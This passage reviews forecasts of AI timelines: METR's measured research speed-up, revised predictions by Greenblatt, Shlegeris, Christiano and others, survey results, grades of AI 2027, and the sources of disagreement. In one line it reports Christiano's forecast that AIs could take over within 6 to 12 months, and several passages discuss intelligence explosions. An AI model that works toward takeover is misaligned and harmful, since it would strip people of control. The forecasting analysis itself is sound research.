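| Keep only the model's runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | Median February 2027 |

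The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it appears, because nearly all of them rest on data from one company. If staff surveys, benchmark scores and automation ratings at Anthropic all overstate the trend, the methods will all err in the same direction.

Another weakness of the February date is that it depends on the few runs of the August model, fewer than 400 of 10,000, that would match METR's estimate. Many of those runs may match it because they overestimate AI's research taste. In the median case, AI's research taste already equals a median human researcher's in September 2026. The agents behind the rejected NeurIPS papers were well below that standard. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research, cited in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put the newer Claude Opus 5 level with human experts, but on tasks with checkable answers. Also requiring a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in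 May made the predicted dates later, because in most runs that reach 1.7 by November, the speed-up grows faster than that.

Several other people revised their forecasts. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, said he had been seriously wrong and that METR's report made him think superintelligence within one to two years was much more likely. His colleague Buck Shlegeris put the chance of superintelligence within the next year at about one in three. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's finding against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

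Paul Christiano also published new predictions. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. These predictions don't contradict his earlier case for gradual change, which never required the whole process to be slow.

Others changed their minds little or not at all. Zvi made only minor updates because he had already expected much of the acceleration. He puts a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, and would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming no deliberate slowdown. Ord argues that Claude Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-time jump in ability. Allowing for that jump lowers the measured acceleration to about 1.4-fold. Shlegeris replied that METR relied mainly on the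 evidence that Anthropic redacted. Naam was also unmoved because he thinks forecasters rely on the wrong measure.

### What surveys have asked

Surveys include a wider range of people than these small groups of specialists, but their questions differ so much that the answers are hard to compare.

In an August 2025 pilot study, METR asked small groups of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) about a threefold acceleration of AI progress by 2029. In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. It showed some of them an argument that technological progress could become more than ten times as fast within five years if AI did nearly all research and development, and asked how likely the argument was to be broadly correct.

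The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of experts and superforecasters in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as AI that is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median panellist gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. The institute then asked panellists to forecast a year, assuming that this agreement would happen.

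Individual forecasts use other definitions. According to The Decoder, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave probabilities in May 2026 for an AI that builds its successor with no human involvement. In *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander uses AGI to mean AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs. A METR note from February 2026 describes a deliberately simple model by Thomas Kwa that estimates when 99 percent of AI research and development will be automated.

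| Forecast | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| METR pilot, 2025 | AI progress becomes three times as fast by 2029 | Experts 20%, superforecasters 8% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | The argument for tenfold faster technological progress is broadly correct | Median answer "about even chance" |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | Experts 2050, superforecasters 2047 |
| Clark, 2026 | AI builds its successor without people | About 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 |
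| Alexander, 2026 | AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 |
| Kwa, 2026 | 99% of AI research and development automated | About 2032 |

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This target often appears alongside timeline forecasts, but it comes with no probability, and the company itself will decide whether its system qualifies.

GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, the summary of a paper published on 28 September 2026, is cautious about dates. The paper has more than 20 authors, including Clark, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The summary says that some experts expect full automation within the next few years, and that "preliminary evidence" suggests this could produce years of progress in months. The Brazilian magazine Exame reported that the paper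 also mentions tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028. The author list shows that senior people at competing companies and prominent academics take the possibility seriously, but not that they agree on its probability.

### How earlier forecasts have done

Most forecasts of full automation and superintelligence have not yet reached their predicted dates, so the record consists of intermediate predictions. AI 2027 made many of these. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared actual and predicted rates of change. A score of 100 percent means that a measure is changing at the predicted rate, and 50 percent means that it is changing at half that rate. Their aggregate score was about 65 percent in February 2026 and rose to about 75 percent by July. In August they gave a range of 70 to 90 percent.

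The aggregate score depends on which predictions are averaged and how. When Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged individual predictions instead of categories, the February score was already 75 percent, with a median of 84. Second Thoughts objected that AI's speed-up of research, arguably the most important prediction, was at only 17 percent of its forecast value, while benchmark scores and data centre construction kept the total high. Revenue was at 80 percent of its forecast value and later exceeded it. Part of the research shortfall came from the forecasters later lowering their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

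By November the same authors calculated that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. Research had become faster, but the evidence had also changed, from estimates of how much AI helps researchers to METR's measurement of progress at one company. If Ord's 1.4 is right and AI still accounts for 80 percent of the extra pace, the speed-up from AI is only about 1.3-fold.

That would also change how accurate Greenblatt's forecast looks. Zvi reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, which is far too low by METR's central estimate but roughly right by Ord's.

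Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) judged it unlikely that AI would complete month-long tasks with 80 percent reliability by the start of 2028. A working month is about 167 hours, or 5.4 doublings from Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon of 4 hours. If each doubling takes four months, AI would reach month-long tasks in January 2028, so the prediction now looks about as likely to be wrong as right. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that time horizons on easily checked programming tasks were about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, while its author had expected them to be about 4 times as long.

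Some companies have been too optimistic. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* turned that prediction into a testable claim and judged it unlikely to come true. With a few months left, people still direct Anthropic's research. However, Rodriguez reports that the company says in its latest share-offering filing that it has now crossed its own, narrower threshold for accelerated research.

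The evidence hardest to reconcile with the faster forecasts comes from AI companies' everyday work. Naam calculates from company data that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on real research tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The horizons on METR's benchmark, extrapolated from ECI scores, are 33 and 41 times as long. METR has long estimated that an expert on a particular project can be up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled people it times on its benchmark tasks. If the full tenfold difference applies, the remaining gap is only three- to fourfold, close to the factor of 2 or 3 that Redwood Research gives for randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies.

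Even a fixed 100-fold gap would put real-task horizons less than seven doublings, or about 27 months, behind benchmark horizons. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's real-task horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Redwood Research saw no rapid growth in the gap. If Naam is right, extending the benchmark trend gives dates that are too early by an increasing amount. But Naam's comparison covers only a few months at one company, and the mix of tasks can change as staff give their agents harder work.

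The AI Futures forecasts assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, which will make them harder to score. Anthropic's chief executive has called for an industry-wide slowdown, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind support one. If companies have slowed down and no Superhuman AI Researcher appears in 2027, observers will have to judge whether the forecast was wrong or its assumption about speed didn't hold.

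### Where forecasters disagree

Forecasts differ partly because they define the threshold differently. A commenter on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) said his timeline was shorter than Lifland's for an Automated Coder but longer for TED-AI. Clark's event can also come later than a Superhuman AI Researcher, because it requires a company to hand over the work.

Differences in definition explain little of the widest disagreement. The AI Futures forecasts give a 35 to 65 percent chance of TED-AI before 2028, while the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives 2050 for AGI. TED-AI requires AI to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is at least as demanding as the panel's standard of outperforming the 90th-percentile professional. Using the same definition would therefore not close the gap and could widen it. Timing may account for some of the gap, because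 the panel answered about six months before METR's assessment. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

The rest concerns when AI reaches the threshold and what happens then, and many surveys cannot separate the two. Suppose a threefold acceleration by 2029 could happen only after AI matched top human researchers. The experts' 20 percent could then come from a 40 percent chance of reaching that point in time and a 50 percent chance of the acceleration following, or from 25 and 80 percent. The superforecasters' 8 percent could come from 40 and 20 percent, or from 16 and 50. The groups might agree on when AI will reach the threshold and disagree about what will follow, or the reverse.

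AI Impacts' survey partly separates doubt about when AI could do the research from doubt about what would follow. The median respondent gave the argument for explosive progress about even odds, yet the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. For many respondents, the late date must reflect the first kind of doubt more than the second.

People who follow AI research closely now disagree less about when the threshold will be reached and more about what happens afterwards. Zvi and the AI Futures forecasters are on opposite sides of 50 percent for 2027, but not far apart. For the next step, Lifland and colleagues cite a simple model by Davidson in which AI reaches superintelligence in about a year if software improvements alone can sustain an intelligence explosion. Alexander calls the speed of self-improvement one of the biggest unknowns in his forecast. He writes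 that with far more AI talent than compute, progress "could fizzle out completely" or "go vertical".
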